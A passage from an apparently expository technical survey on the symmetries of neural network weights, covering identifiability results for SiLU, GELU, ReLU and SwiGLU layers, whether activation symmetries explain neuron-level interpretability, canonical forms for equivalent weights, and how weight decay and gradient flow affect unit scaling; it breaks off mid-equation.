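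in which no two units are equal or opposite. Suppose that some of the c's are not zero. Among the units with non-zero c, choose the one with the longest w. It becomes infinite wherever w·x + b = iπ. Another unit could become infinite at all of these inputs only if its weights and bias were an odd multiple of w and b, which would make its weights at least three times as long. No such unit exists, so nothing cancels the infinite term. This is a contradiction, and every c must be zero.

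Each unit in the first layer therefore matches a unit in the second that has the same outgoing weights, and whose incoming weights and bias are either all the same or all negated. The linear remainder must also be zero, which means the sign flips must cancel. The only layers equivalent to such a SiLU layer are therefore those obtained by reordering its units and applying sign flips that cancel.

The same argument proves Sussmann's theorem for tanh, which becomes infinite at odd multiples of iπ/2. A tanh unit can flip on its own because flipping it leaves no linear remainder.

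GELU is finite at every complex number, so we need a different argument, based on its second derivative, (2 − z²)φ(z). Along a straight line through input space, each unit's pre-activation is αt + β, where t is the position on the line. The second derivative of the unit's contribution shrinks roughly like e^(−(αt + β)²/2) as t grows. The unit with the smallest |α| shrinks most slowly, and if several units share that value, the one with the smallest αβ does. We can choose the line so that no two units have equal or opposite pairs (α, β). Exactly one term then shrinks most slowly, and the others eventually become too small to cancel it. GELU layers therefore have the same equivalents as SiLU layers.

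For SwiGLU, a unit computes SiLU(g·x)(duᵀ)x, and we can repeat the SiLU argument with the longest gate row. If no two gate rows are equal or opposite, the layer's function determines each g up to sign and each matrix duᵀ exactly. Flipping some of the gate rows preserves the function only if the resulting quadratic terms cancel. Two units that share a gate row contribute

SiLU(g·x)(d₁u₁ᵀ + d₂u₂ᵀ)x

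so the function determines only the sum of their matrices, and any invertible mixture of the two units would work.

Flips cancel only when the weights satisfy exact equations. So for almost all weights, reordering the neurons of a GELU or SiLU layer gives every layer of the same width that computes the same function. For a SwiGLU layer, combinations of reordering and rescaling give every such layer.

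### Deep networks with smooth activations

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the function of a deep tanh network determines its architecture and weights up to reorderings and sign flips, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy. Vlačić and Bölcskei later removed these conditions. They showed how to derive every equivalent network from affine relations between units, unless some network without such relations outputs zero everywhere, which they proved cannot happen for tanh and a class of similar activations. They also proved that a network's function determines the network up to reordering for a family of sigmoid-like activations that can approximate a wide range of functions.

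Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for a broad class of activations, namely that every function an MLP computes has some set of weights that is identifiable once we ignore inactive and duplicate units. The conjecture does not cover every set of weights because, for example, a unit with zero outgoing weights may still have arbitrary incoming ones. Setting those to zero as well makes the network an exact copy of a smaller network. Proofs exist for tanh and sigmoid-like activations, for activations that raise their input to a sufficiently high power, and for linear networks whose hidden layers all have the same width.

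The conjecture can hold for GELU and SiLU only if cancelling sign flips count as symmetries alongside the intertwiners. Otherwise, the earlier example 2σ(z) − σ(2z), which has no redundant units, would be a counterexample. Shahverdi and colleagues raise the same concern about ReLU and suggest that the conjecture may need larger symmetry groups in that case.

Their experiments indicate that training can produce weights close to these exceptions. In the first layer of a small GELU autoencoder, a network trained here to reproduce CIFAR-10 images, many units had a partner with nearly opposite incoming weights. Such a pair can pass on a linear function of the image, which helps the network reproduce it.

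The researchers had also trained the autoencoders to give a mirrored output for a mirrored image, and they tested how well a linear map could turn the first layer's activations for an image into those for its mirror image. The median relative error was 2.9% for tanh, whose units mostly swapped places or changed sign, as its intertwiners allow. For GELU, the error was 40% at the first layer's activations and 11% after the next linear map, where opposite units combine into a linear function.

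### One hidden layer of ReLU units

For ReLU, creases play the same role as infinite values do for SiLU. A unit has a crease along the hyperplane where it switches on, and only another unit with the same hyperplane can cancel that crease. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* proves that if a sum of ReLU units has no crease, merging duplicates leaves only opposite pairs of units, and each pair adds up to a linear function.

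If no two units in a network share a hyperplane and every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, any equivalent network with the same number of units must have the same creases. It can therefore differ only by reordering, positive rescaling and sign flips whose linear terms cancel. For almost all weights, no flips cancel. The classification also covers networks with opposite pairs, where one set of pairs can replace another that has the same linear sum.

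### Units that are always on or always off

Deeper ReLU networks have other symmetries because the outputs of one ReLU layer, which are never negative, are the inputs to the next. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of two first-layer units, and consider a second-layer unit that contributes

3 max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) = 3h₁ + 6h₂ + 3

This unit is always on. Raising its bias from 1 to 5 adds 12 to its contribution for every input, and lowering the next layer's bias by 12 restores the output. Neither reordering nor rescaling produces this change, so it is a hidden symmetry.

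Unlike the freedom that comes from duplicates, this freedom remains when the weights change slightly, because the incoming weights and bias are still positive and the unit is still always on. In a deep network, the weight settings with such hidden symmetries therefore form a set of positive measure, and for these settings the standard ReLU group does not account for all the weights that compute the same function.

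Several always-on units in the same layer can also mix, since together they compute a linear function of h. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that j such units typically have j² dimensions of freedom beyond rescaling, if j is smaller than both the number of inputs to the layer and the number of outputs. The biases account for j of these dimensions and mixing for the rest.

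A unit such as max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) is always off. Its outgoing weights can be anything, and its incoming weights and bias can be any negative numbers.

A second layer can also conceal where a first-layer unit switches on. Take

f(x) = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ − 6), with h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂)

The outer unit can be on only when h₁ is greater than 3, so the crease of h₁ at x₁ = 0 never affects the output. We can replace h₁ with max(0, x₁ + 1) and −6 with −8:

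f(x) = max(0, 2 max(0, x₁ + 1) − h₂ − 8)

When x₁ is at least 0, the 2 gained inside cancels the change in bias. When x₁ is negative, both versions give zero.

No hidden unit in this example is redundant. Where f is positive, its gradient is (2, 0) if x₂ is negative and (2, −1) if x₂ is positive. A single first-layer unit could not produce gradients in two different directions. This freedom also remains after small changes to the weights.

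### Functional dimension

Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter a network's function. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all the weights and biases form a matrix, and the rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways to alter the outputs on those inputs. The functional dimension at a given set of weights is the largest rank over all finite sets of inputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value over all weights.

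Rescaling a ReLU unit never changes the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of ten units and one output has 341 weights and biases and 30 hidden units, so its functional dimension is at most 311. At weights where a unit is always on, the functional dimension is lower still, because changing that unit's bias has the same effect as changing the next layer's biases. Like the rank test for polynomial networks, functional dimension detects continuous weight changes that preserve the function, but not isolated sign flips.

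In 2023 it was still unclear which ReLU architectures had any weights without hidden symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that the set of such weights has positive measure whenever no layer is narrower than the input. They also described several sources of hidden symmetry. For example, if two units in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them has no effect.

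They estimated functional dimension in 5,000 randomly initialised networks of each architecture to see how common hidden symmetries are. Each network had one output and hidden layers as wide as its input. The table shows the share of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension.

| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

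Using too few inputs can only make the estimated dimension too low, so the true shares may be higher, but the results were similar with different numbers of inputs. Hidden symmetries became much more common as depth increased. As width increased, they became less common if the input dimension grew too, but slightly more common if it stayed at five. These figures are for networks before training, and training could raise or lower them.

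### Newer results for deep ReLU networks

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) extends the theorem to every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that the weights remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. The functional dimension of each architecture therefore equals the upper bound, which is 311 in the example. It is still unknown whether networks with a hidden layer of width one can have identifiable weights.

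The proof uses the creases, the surfaces where units switch on or off. A second-layer unit's crease bends wherever it crosses the hyperplane of a first-layer unit. From these bends, we can tell which unit belongs to the earlier layer and, with enough crossings, recover the weights. The proof constructs a network layer by layer so that every unit's crease visibly crosses the creases of all units in the next layer. Small changes to the weights preserve these crossings.

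Crossings alone do not determine the signs of units in the last hidden layer. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* gives a counterexample to a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues used. The counterexample has two inputs and three flips that cancel, and it meets the lemma's geometric conditions but is not identifiable. The newer proof uses the rank condition mentioned earlier, which prevents flips from cancelling.

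An open set of identifiable weights need not include almost all weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* also proves that an architecture can have another open set in which the weights are minimal but not identifiable. Weights are minimal if no network computes the same function with fewer hidden units in some layers and no more in any other. The function f above shows how this can happen, because its network is minimal but the crease of h₁ can move without changing f. Removing redundant units therefore doesn't always make a ReLU network identifiable, although it does for tanh networks.

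For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues determined exactly when hidden symmetries occur, provided the first hidden layer has at least two units and is no wider than the input. Apart from a set of measure zero, the weights fail to be identifiable only in these cases:

- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on
- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off
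- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while all its other incoming weights and its bias are negative, as in f

The test needs only the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases. If all sign patterns are equally likely, we can count them to find the share of weights that are identifiable. With n₁ units in the first hidden layer and n₂ in the second, it is

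(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1))

A unit's n₁ weights and bias all have the same sign with probability 2^(−n₁), which gives the first term. The second term removes the patterns that hide a crease. When both hidden layers have the same width, the share is 53% for width 2, 85% for width 5 and 99% for width 10. Always-on and always-off units of this kind are therefore rare in wide networks with two hidden layers. Grigsby and colleagues found lower shares at the same widths because they studied deeper networks, where later layers receive only part of the non-negative range.

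Those restrictions also mean that checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time cannot establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network can be unidentifiable even when each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own. For polynomial networks, however, checking consecutive layers can rule out continuous freedom in the whole network.

A transformer's MLP block has only one hidden layer, and its inputs can be positive or negative, so these mechanisms do not apply directly. But normalisation can have a similar effect by limiting the length of the input. With RMSNorm, and its gains absorbed into the weights, a d-dimensional input has length at most about √d. A ReLU unit whose bias exceeds √d‖w‖ is always on, and one whose bias is below −√d‖w‖ is always off. Blocks without biases have no such units, as long as inputs can point in every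 direction.

### Agreement on finitely many inputs

All the results so far concern networks that agree on every possible input. If we require agreement only on a dataset, many more weight changes become possible. Take the ReLU network

y = σ(x) + σ(x − 1) + σ(3 − x)

Its outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are 3 and 4. Replace the last unit with σ(5x), which contributes 5 and 10 at these points. Changing the outgoing weights of the other two units to −2 restores both outputs:

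y = −2σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + σ(5x)

But at x = 0, the original network gives 3 and the new one gives 0.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, turn this idea into an explicit family of symmetries for any k inputs and any layer with more than k hidden units. Choose k units whose activations on the k inputs form an invertible k × k matrix S. Then change the incoming and outgoing weights of all the other units in any way. Let R be the matrix of original outputs minus what the changed units now contribute. Setting the outgoing weights of the k chosen units to

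RS⁻¹

restores the output on all k inputs, because multiplying by S gives back R. The incoming weights of the chosen units stay the same, so S does too, and we can apply further changes in the same way.

These symmetries are data-dependent because the compensation uses the inputs, which an intertwiner does not need. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for smooth activations, a large class of continuous weight changes that preserve the outputs on k inputs can be built from steps that each alter at most k + 1 units. One can therefore look for symmetries in small parts of a network and extend them to the whole. They used this approach to train models that find symmetries automatically, including in pretrained transformers.

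A block with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units, 512 outputs and no biases has 2,097,152 weights. Fixing its outputs on 1,000 inputs imposes 512,000 equations, which leaves at least 1,585,152 dimensions of freedom for almost every setting of the weights. The explicit family above provides 1,073,152 of them. By comparison, the intertwiner group has dimension 2,048 for ReLU and 0 for GELU.

Each additional input adds up to 512 equations, so this count guarantees some freedom in the weights for any number of inputs below 4,096. In a language model, every token position supplies a separate input to the block, so a few long documents can exceed that number. Some freedom can remain with more inputs if the dataset doesn't cover part of the input space. For example, if a ReLU unit is off on every input in a dataset of any size, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the outputs on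 that dataset.

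## Do activation symmetries explain why single neurons are studied?

Researchers who interpret neural networks often study hidden units, which they usually call neurons, one at a time. They find the inputs that activate a neuron most and give it a label such as "table lamp". But a hidden layer of n neurons is an n-dimensional space, and the neurons are only n of its infinitely many directions. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the intertwiner group may justify the special attention these directions get. The argument runs as follows:

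- Without an activation, any invertible matrix can mix the neurons without changing the function, so no single neuron has a meaning of its own.
- A coordinatewise activation allows only reordering and rescaling, so the neurons stay separate.
- The features a network represents, such as fur in an image or a plural subject in a sentence, therefore tend to line up with single neurons.

The first two statements describe what the architecture allows, and the earlier proofs support them. The third is about what training produces, and it does not follow from the first two. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes of a layer a privileged basis when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes them special. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with the axes but does not guarantee this.

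### Which directions the group singles out

Godfrey and colleagues proved that the ReLU intertwiners are exactly the invertible matrices that permute the n coordinate rays. The coordinate ray of neuron i consists of all non-negative multiples of e_i. An invertible matrix that permutes these rays sends each e_i to a positive multiple of some e_j, with a different j for each i, so it is a permutation matrix times a positive diagonal one. Conversely, every such product permutes the rays.

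We can also recover the axes from the group. If every ReLU intertwiner maps a particular finite set of rays to itself, each ray in the set must lie along a positive or negative coordinate axis. For example, the set could not contain the ray through (1, 1), because repeatedly doubling the first coordinate gives infinitely many different rays, through (2, 1), (4, 1), (8, 1) and so on.

This second half fails for GELU. Its group contains only permutations, so the images of any ray form a finite set that the group preserves. With two neurons, the rays through (1, 2) and (2, 1) are one such set. The GELU group therefore preserves the axes but does not distinguish them from other directions. The axes are still special because they are the only directions along which GELU acts on each coordinate separately, but we can't deduce this from the group alone. In a SwiGLU layer, rescaling can also flip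 the sign of an activation, so both halves of the theorem hold if we replace rays with whole lines.

### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

In their retraining experiment, Godfrey and colleagues found that later layers adapted better to a random ReLU intertwiner than to a random rotation. They used a network with five layers and no residual connections, repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds, and drew the intertwiner's positive rescalings from a lognormal distribution.

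*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) started with a similar network that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the inputs to the first layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the others, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. The error grew with each layer, until the rotated layers were about as useful as layers with untrained random weights.

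These experiments show that trained weights depend on the axes along which the activation acts, but they are little evidence of what single neurons represent. A layer that spread every feature over all its neurons would also break if we rotated it before the activation, because ReLU would then act on different combinations of the inputs. The result also depends on freezing the layer, since training could otherwise change W_in to Q⁻¹W_in and cancel the rotation Q.

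### Counting interpretable neurons

A more direct test is to compare how easily neurons and other directions can be interpreted. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the images that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random combinations of neurons. In both cases, the images for a given direction seemed to have something in common, so the researchers concluded that neurons were no better than a random basis for interpreting the network.

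In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual impression with a count. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts from a set of 1,197. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the intersection of its regions with the concept's regions, divided by their union, exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

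They applied this method to 256 neurons in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places. A random rotation of the activations reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it by multiplying by Qᵀ. So two representations can be equally useful to a network while one is much easier to label neuron by neuron.

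Godfrey and colleagues used the same method to test whether the activation was responsible. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet:

| Model | Activation on the residual output | Interpretable neurons as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| ResNet-50 without this ReLU | none | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The two ResNets are the most informative pair because their designs differ only in the ReLU. Their results fit the argument, although the models without the activation started with far fewer interpretable neurons, so that number could not fall as far.

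The intertwiner group does not explain the increase in ConvNeXt. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them should make no difference on average. The increase means that ConvNeXt's neurons were harder to interpret than random directions, so the axes were special in some way even without an activation. The intertwiner group also does not explain why the count rose for a convolutional layer inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50.

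### Special axes without an activation

The residual stream of a transformer has no coordinatewise activation either, and we can rotate it freely if the normalisation allows. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, nevertheless found that its axes were special. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extremely large values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3 along the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

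The effect remained when they replaced the normalisation with a version that treats all directions equally. Rotating the trained model barely changed its performance, so its performance did not depend on these axes. They then trained another model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. This model performed as well as the original, but its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3.

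Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, the standard method for training transformers. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rotating the weights changes how they train, even if it doesn't change the function. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, because the special axes disappeared in small language models when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. A layer's axes can therefore be meaningful even if rotating the layer leaves the function unchanged, because training may not share that symmetry.

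The axes of the residual stream carry some meaning, but not much. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, paired each coordinate in one language model with the most similar coordinate in another and measured their correlation on new sentences. Across 12 pairs of models, the average was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in every pair. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes. In a separate comparison of models at different stages of training, the advantage of the original axes started close to zero and grew.

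Training can create special axes on its own, so isolating the activation's effect requires removing the other causes. Bird (2025) did this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by training small autoencoders using plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation. One network had 24 neurons but applied tanh along 48 other directions. After training, its hidden vectors clustered around those directions rather than the neurons' axes.

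*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared ordinary tanh with the radial version described earlier, which matches it along the axes but has every rotation as an intertwiner. Hidden vectors tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay spread out with the radial version. Leaky ReLU and its radial counterpart differed in the same way. This is good evidence that an activation's symmetry influences what a network learns, though it comes only from small networks that reconstruct images. Clusters near an axis also need not correspond to human concepts.

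### Special axes need not carry single concepts

The intertwiner group is the same before and after training, and the same for a network trained on random labels, so we can't use it to determine whether a neuron represents one concept.

For example, suppose that a and b are two features, each either 0 or 1, and that a ReLU layer computes

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + 2b)

Both neurons respond to both features, but the next layer can recover them exactly, as a = 2h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂ − h₁. A layer with h₁ = a and h₂ = b would have the same intertwiner group. Networks can also use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Some neurons must then respond to several features, whatever the activation function is.

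A stronger conclusion requires assumptions about the task. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks' representations differ only by an affine map at two consecutive layers, every neuron the first network uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the second network. The counterparts match exactly for softplus and up to scale for ReLU. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. If solving the task takes at least m used neurons in that layer, then at least m of the layer's neurons have counterparts.

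This result explains how a hard task could lead different networks to the same neurons, provided their representations already agree up to an affine map. Each of those neurons could still respond to several concepts.

### GELU and SwiGLU neurons

Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from ReLU networks. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared four types of layer on synthetic data with 25 clusters, each with a different input direction that determined the correct output. Every layer had 4,096 neurons, but only some contributed noticeably to the output. They called a contributing neuron specialised if its incoming weights pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. For gated layers, both the gate row and the linear row had to do so. They then checked whether more than half of a specialised neuron's squared activation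 came from its own cluster.

| Layer | Contributing neurons | Specialised, as a share of contributing neurons | Mainly active on their own cluster, as a share of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

With randomly oriented weights, almost no neurons were specialised, so all four layers had learned to align neurons with clusters. But the results do not follow the size of the symmetry groups. Specialised neurons were least selective in the GELU layer, which has the smallest group, and most selective in the ReGLU layer, which has the largest.

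In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU, chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They looked for small sets of hidden neurons or MLP output coordinates that preserve the model's preference when all the others are fixed at their average values. The sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller. With a better selection method, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

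Arora and colleagues attribute the 100-fold difference to the privileged basis of the hidden layer. That is plausible, but an MLP's output differs from its hidden layer by more than a rotation. It has fewer coordinates, and each one adds up contributions from all the hidden neurons. Rotating the hidden activations would test the explanation more directly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. Gemma uses GEGLU, as Gerstner and Schütze note, and the others use SwiGLU. Although a transcoder's features can have any directions, many closely matched single neurons in both their incoming and outgoing weights. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these features made up 6% to 37% of all features, depending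 on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations.

These matches alone do not show that neurons correspond to concepts. For almost all weights, a gated layer's function determines its neurons up to reordering and rescaling, so a good imitation might recover the neurons whatever they represent. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how interpretable the neurons were, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On the inputs that activated them most, these features scored about as well as transcoder features. On inputs from the whole range of activations, they scored noticeably worse, because weaker activations often came from several unrelated groups of inputs.

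The matching method also depends on the scale of the weights. For a neuron with gate row g and linear row u, Shabalin and Piotrowski use u + g and u − g as the input directions for positive and negative activations. Rescaling u changes these directions, but the function stays the same if the output column is rescaled to compensate. For example, if g = (1, 0) and u = (3, 4), then u + g = (4, 4), but dividing u by 5 and multiplying the output column by 5 changes u + g to (1.6, 0.8). Scaling g and u to length 1 before combining them would remove this dependence and give the leading eigenvectors of the quadratic form (g·x)(u·x).

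Some methods look for several meanings within one neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses only the weights to learn rotations that split a neuron's weight vector into components, each intended to represent a single concept. The method still starts from individual neurons, but it identifies concepts with directions in a neuron's weights rather than with the whole neuron.

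## How can one set of weights be chosen to stand for all its equivalents?

A canonical form is a fixed rule that picks one representative from each class of equivalent weights. The rule must return the same representative for all weights in a class, and that representative must belong to the class. Two networks then have the same canonical form exactly when a symmetry in the stated group relates them.

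A canonical form removes only the symmetries derived above for each layer type, so it doesn't remove the extra freedom that exists only for particular weights. In the duplicate-unit example, outgoing weights of 3 and 4 give the same function as 100 and −93, but the two versions have different canonical forms.

### A recipe for each layer

We first fix the scale of each unit. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, we can multiply w and b by λ = 1/‖w‖ and divide u by λ, which makes ‖w‖ = 1. Or we can balance the unit by choosing λ = √(‖u‖/‖w‖), which makes both norms equal to √(‖w‖‖u‖). A unit with w = 0 or u = 0 has no balanced version, but such a unit is redundant.

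The table gives the balanced recipe for each layer. In the SwiGLU row, u is the linear row and d is the output column. In the bilinear row, l and r are the two input rows and u is the output column.

| Layer | Scale | Sign and row order |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | multiply w and b by √(‖u‖/‖w‖), divide u by the same number | no choice to make |
| Squared ReLU | multiply w and b by the cube root of ‖u‖/‖w‖, divide u by the square of that number | no choice to make |
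| GELU | no choice to make | no choice to make |
| tanh | no choice to make | make the first non-zero entry of w positive |
| SwiGLU | multiply u by √(‖d‖/‖u‖), divide d by the same number | make the first non-zero entry of u positive |
| Bilinear | give l, r and u the same norm, the cube root of ‖l‖‖r‖‖u‖ | make the first non-zero entries of l and r positive, then put the two rows in dictionary order |

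The last step for every layer is to sort the units in dictionary order, comparing their first weights, then their second weights if the first are equal, and so on. Sorting has to come last because rescaling and sign flips change the weights being compared. If two units have identical weights, their order makes no difference.

Take a SwiGLU layer with two units:

- unit 1 has g = (1, 0), u = (−6, −8) and d = (−2, −1.5)
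- unit 2 has g = (0, 2), u = (0, −8) and d = (2, 0)

In unit 1, ‖u‖ = 10 and ‖d‖ = 2.5, so we multiply u by ½ and d by 2. This gives u = (−3, −4) and d = (−4, −3), and flipping the sign of both gives u = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3). In unit 2 the norms are 8 and 2, so the factor is again ½, and after the flip u = (0, 4) and d = (−4, 0). The gate rows have not changed. Unit 2 has the smaller first gate weight, so it moves to the front.

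Kim uses a coarser version of balancing, with one scaling factor for each pair of matrices instead of one for each unit. This picks a unique set of weights if all units must be rescaled by the same factor, but not if each unit can have its own. Suppose one ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 10. The two matrices have equal norms, so Kim's procedure doesn't change them, although both units are far from balanced.

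### Why the chosen weights can jump

Sorting is unstable near ties. For example, two GELU units with incoming weights (1.00, 5) and (1.01, −5) are in order by first entry. If training raises the 1.00 to 1.02, the units swap places. The weights have barely changed, but the second entries in the canonical form go from 5 and −5 to −5 and 5.

Single numbers don't have this problem because two numbers change places only when they are equal, whereas two vectors can change places when their first entries are equal but all their other entries differ.

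Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no canonical form for reordering two or more vectors is continuous when each vector has at least two entries, so a cleverer rule cannot avoid the jumps.

Two points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) show why. Suppose the rule lists (1, 0) first, and both points then rotate half a turn about the origin. They never meet, so a continuous rule must keep listing the same moving point first, which ends at (−1, 0). The pair of positions is the same as at the start, but the rule now lists (−1, 0) first, so its answer does not depend only on the pair.

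The choice of sign in a SwiGLU layer fails for the same reason, since we can turn u and d gradually into −u and −d. With the rule in the table, the jump comes when the first entry of u passes through zero. For example, (0.01, 4) stays as it is, while (−0.01, 4) becomes (0.01, −4). With positive rescaling, by contrast, the balanced weights vary continuously as long as neither norm reaches zero.

This matters when a canonical form is the input to another program, such as one that predicts a network's accuracy from its weights. The prediction can jump even though the network has hardly changed. Dym and colleagues show that averaging the predictions over different orderings, counting each ordering equally, is guaranteed to give a continuous result only if the average covers all n! orderings.

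Their remedy is to sort the vectors along several fixed directions and count each ordering in proportion to the smallest gap between any two vectors along that direction. As two vectors approach a tie, that ordering's contribution falls to zero, so the result doesn't jump when they switch places. For n distinct vectors with k entries each, n(k − 1) directions are enough. A GELU layer with 2,048 units and 1,024 weights per unit would need about 2.1 million directions, so in practice one would have to sample them.

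Dym and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, each turned into 100 points in random order. A small network that received the points sorted from left to right classified 85.6% correctly. Weighted averaging reached 88.4% with 25 sampled orderings per image, but only 75.5% with one. The gain over sorting is modest and requires 25 evaluations per image instead of one.

Jumps are harmless when checking whether two networks are exactly equivalent, but to measure how far apart two similar networks are, it is safer to pair their units directly than to sort each network's units separately.

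### Weight decay favours balanced units

Does training pick a representative without any help? Weight decay, in its original form, adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of squared weights. Rescaling a ReLU unit by λ leaves the loss on the data unchanged but turns the unit's part of the penalty into

λ²(‖w‖² + b²) + ‖u‖²/λ²

The product of the two terms does not depend on λ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Every unit therefore satisfies ‖w‖² + b² = ‖u‖² at any minimum of the penalised loss, because otherwise we could lower the penalty by rescaling the unit.

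The ReLU unit used earlier, with w = (3, 4), b = 10 and u = 2, has a sum of squares of 129. Balancing it with λ ≈ 0.42 reduces the sum to 44.7 without changing its function. Many training recipes leave biases out of the penalty, in which case the condition is ‖w‖ = ‖u‖, the balanced form in the table.

The same argument gives ‖u‖ = ‖d‖ for a SwiGLU unit and three equal norms for a bilinear unit. For squared ReLU, the outgoing weights are divided by λ², so the weight decay penalty is smallest when ‖w‖² + b² = 2‖u‖² rather than when the norms are equal.

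### What gradient flow conserves

Without weight decay, the loss is the same for all rescaled copies. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, then preserves whatever imbalance the weights start with.

To see this, write L for the loss and ∇_w L, ∂_b L and ∇_u L for its derivatives with respect to one ReLU unit's weights. Since L(λw, λb, u/λ) does not depend on λ, its derivative at λ = 1 is zero:

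w·∇_w L + b ∂_b L − u·∇_u L = 0

Gradient flow moves each weight at a rate equal to minus its derivative. Hence ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L, and similarly for b² and ‖u‖². The rate of change of

C = ‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖²

is −2 times the left-hand side above, which is zero. So C is conserved, at least while the loss stays differentiable. Kim credits a 2018 paper by Du, Hu and Lee with the corresponding result for whole layers.

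For a SwiGLU unit without biases, the conserved quantity is ‖u‖² − ‖d‖². A bilinear unit has two rescalings and two conserved quantities, ‖l‖² − ‖u‖² and ‖r‖² − ‖u‖². GELU units have no conserved quantities of this kind, because their intertwiner group contains no continuous changes.

The value of C also identifies one representative in each class. C is 121 for the example unit and −95 for the copy with λ = 1/5. It increases with λ whenever the unit's weights are not all zero, so each copy in a class has a different value. Gradient flow changes the function but keeps C constant, so the value of C at initialisation determines which copy represents the final function.

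Adding the weight-decay penalty (α/2)(‖w‖² + b² + ‖u‖²) makes C shrink in proportion to e^(−2αt), where t is the training time. Decay alone multiplies ‖w‖² + b² and ‖u‖² by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The loss gradient counteracts this shrinkage by changing both quantities by equal amounts, which is a larger proportional change for the smaller one. Together, decay and the loss gradient bring the two quantities into balance.

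### Why real optimisers behave differently

Finite steps break the conservation law. With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes C by

η²(‖∇_w L‖² + (∂_b L)² − ‖∇_u L‖²)

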